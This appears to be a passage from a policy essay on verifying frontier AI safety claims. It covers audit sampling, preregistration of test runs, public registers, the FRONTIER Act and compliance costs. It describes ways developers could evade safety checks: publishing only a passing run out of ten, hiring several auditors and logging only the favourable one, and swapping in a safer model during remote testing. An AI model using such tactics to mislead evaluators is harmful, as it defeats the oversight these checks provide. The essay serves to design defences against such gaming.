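Repeating a sample of audits exposes a captured auditor only gradually. If the oversight body repeats one audit in ten, an auditor that wrongly passes five models has a 41% chance of having at least one of those audits repeated. The penalty must therefore be severe. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, would license competing verification organisations and let the government revoke the licence of any whose work proves unreliable, according to Fathom (2026), which championed this approach. Competition could make capture worse unless the oversight body, not the developer, assigned the verifiers.

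The deposit for refutations could deter honest researchers with little money. The oversight body could waive it for anyone whose earlier refutation succeeded, or return it except in cases of fabrication. A developer might also arrange weak refutations of its own claim to win favourable rulings. The register should therefore show how many requests each tester sent, because these weak refutations would inflate a count of rejected ones.

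### Ten runs and one published pass

A developer can report results selectively without falsifying any numbers. Suppose a model's true failure rate is 0.3%, three times the limit, and the test counts as passed if the model handles 536 requests without a failure. The model passes with probability 0.997⁵³⁶, or about 20%. If the developer runs the test ten times with new requests, the chance that the model fails every time is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so the chance that it passes at least once is about 89%. The developer can then publish a passing run and omit the others.

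If the developer has to register each run before it starts, readers see all ten runs, of which an average of two pass. They can also pool the results. In 5,360 requests, this model should give about 16 harmful answers, whereas a model at the 0.1% limit should give about five.

A larger test reduces the problem but does not remove it. With 3,000 requests, ten runs would hardly help the 0.3% model, which passes about once in 8,000 attempts. But a model just over the limit passes 5% of the time, and ten runs raise its chance of at least one pass to 40%. A developer that wants ten attempts could declare them in the plan and require about 5,300 clean answers for a run to pass, which would bring the chance of at least one pass back to 5%.

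*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) documents selective reporting on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the Arena. Some companies could test several variants privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 in one month before it released Llama 4. If 27 variants were equally good, chance alone would make the best score about two standard deviations too high on average. The Arena measures users' preferences, not safety, but a developer could select safety results in the same way. The paper recommends that the Arena permanently publish every submitted result and cap private variants, for example at three at a time. It also notes that nothing guarantees that the model on the leaderboard is the one available to the public.

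In the combined regime, the developer can still rehearse in private with its own requests. This does not raise its chance of passing by luck, because luck in rehearsal does not carry over to 3,000 requests it has never seen. The developer could raise that chance by hiring several auditors and logging only the one that passes the model. Each auditor should therefore log its appointment on the day it signs the contract, before anyone knows the result.

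Auditors should also ask about earlier attempts. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) recommends that reviewers ask how many configurations the researchers tested. Auditors would find the answer hard to verify from records of computing use, because a test of 3,000 requests is tiny compared with a large developer's ordinary traffic. They would have to depend on test records and on employees willing to contradict those records.

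Registration is still rare in AI, and *Safety Under Scaffolding* calls it "virtually non-existent" in safety evaluation. PRML's developer read 29 case studies from a Singaporean testing programme that asks participants to publish their pass thresholds, and could work out the passing rule in only three. The developer has an interest in finding a gap, but has published the document-by-document count for others to check.

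Second opinions are also scarce. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim et al., 2026) collected about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Differences in test settings may explain many of these gaps, but a customer with only one reported figure cannot tell whether another tester would have obtained a different one.

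### Who runs the log and the register

Witnesses can catch a log operator that alters an entry, but not one that rejects or loses a refutation. Two operators with different funders, for example a university and a standards body, could run separate logs. A tester turned away by one could submit to the other, and each could publish how many entries it refused and why.

The register needs more judgement than the log, because someone has to decide whether a claim is current, disputed or expired. *Towards AI Transparency and Accountability*, by Buckley, Byrne and colleagues, proposes public registers run by an AI office in each jurisdiction. A global foundation would maintain a common data format and unique identifiers for companies and AI systems, so that a system could appear in several registers under the same identifier. Each office would choose which measures to require and how much to show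 the public. Every registered system would have an "AI card" of standard measures, so that readers could compare it with its competitors.

The proposal is aimed largely at systems for specific uses, such as sorting job applications, and its examples include measures of how strongly race or postcode influences a decision. A register of frontier safety claims would need different measures, and developers and governments would have to agree on definitions, such as what counts as working intrusion code. The EU's AI Act already provides for a public database, but only for high-risk systems.

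If each office decides what the public sees, countries can agree more easily, but an office can also hide a result that embarrasses a national champion. If the office ran only the register, and independent operators ran the logs, readers could spot a disputed claim that the register still listed as sound. An office could still hide a measure that nobody had logged.

### What it costs and whether small developers could comply

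The audit accounts for most of the expense. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an audit would cost $300,000–600,000 at AAL-1 and $1 million or more at AAL-2. The invented claim needs AAL-2, the lowest level at which they expect auditors to detect cherry-picked results and confirm that the company deploys the tested system. By comparison, PRML's developer wants $30,000 for six months of further work on the software.

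A developer that renewed its claim every three months with a full AAL-2 audit would spend at least $4 million a year. One full audit a year, with automated retests in between, would cost much less, but nobody would regularly look for doctored records until the next audit. A company that earns $5 billion a year would spend less than 0.1% of its revenue on the $4 million option, but a start-up that earns $5 million could not afford it.

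The FRONTIER Act would place heavier demands on larger developers. According to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the opinion newsletter Amuse on X, the bill would require large developers to undergo annual independent audits of whether they follow their own frameworks. Only developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development over three years would need a licensed verifier for continuing assessment. The newsletter warns that a shortage of assessors could effectively ban new companies, which might run out of money while they wait. The bill would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, review the assessor market every year for capacity, barriers to entry and independence, which would reveal a shortage but not train more assessors.

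Small developers could manage the registration step. Carro and colleagues designed their procedure particularly for small and medium-sized teams that lack an established way of testing. But *Reproducibility* cites a survey in which researchers said that registering their plans could make projects longer and more stressful, although they recommended it overall.

A small developer could run the test using the automated assessments that Buckley and colleagues propose. An AI office's server sends questions to the developer's system and collects the answers. The developer knows the goals and structure of the test but not the questions. The office could run the 3,000 requests this way for a fraction of the price of an audit. But it would see only the answers, so a developer could connect a safer model during the test. The register should therefore record how each claim was checked, and the office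 could order a manual investigation if it found a suspicious result.

Many small companies build products on a large developer's model and may want to cite the developer's claim. They could cite it only if they used exactly the system in the log entry. A company that added its own instructions or tools, or switched off classifier version 7, would have a different system and need its own test.
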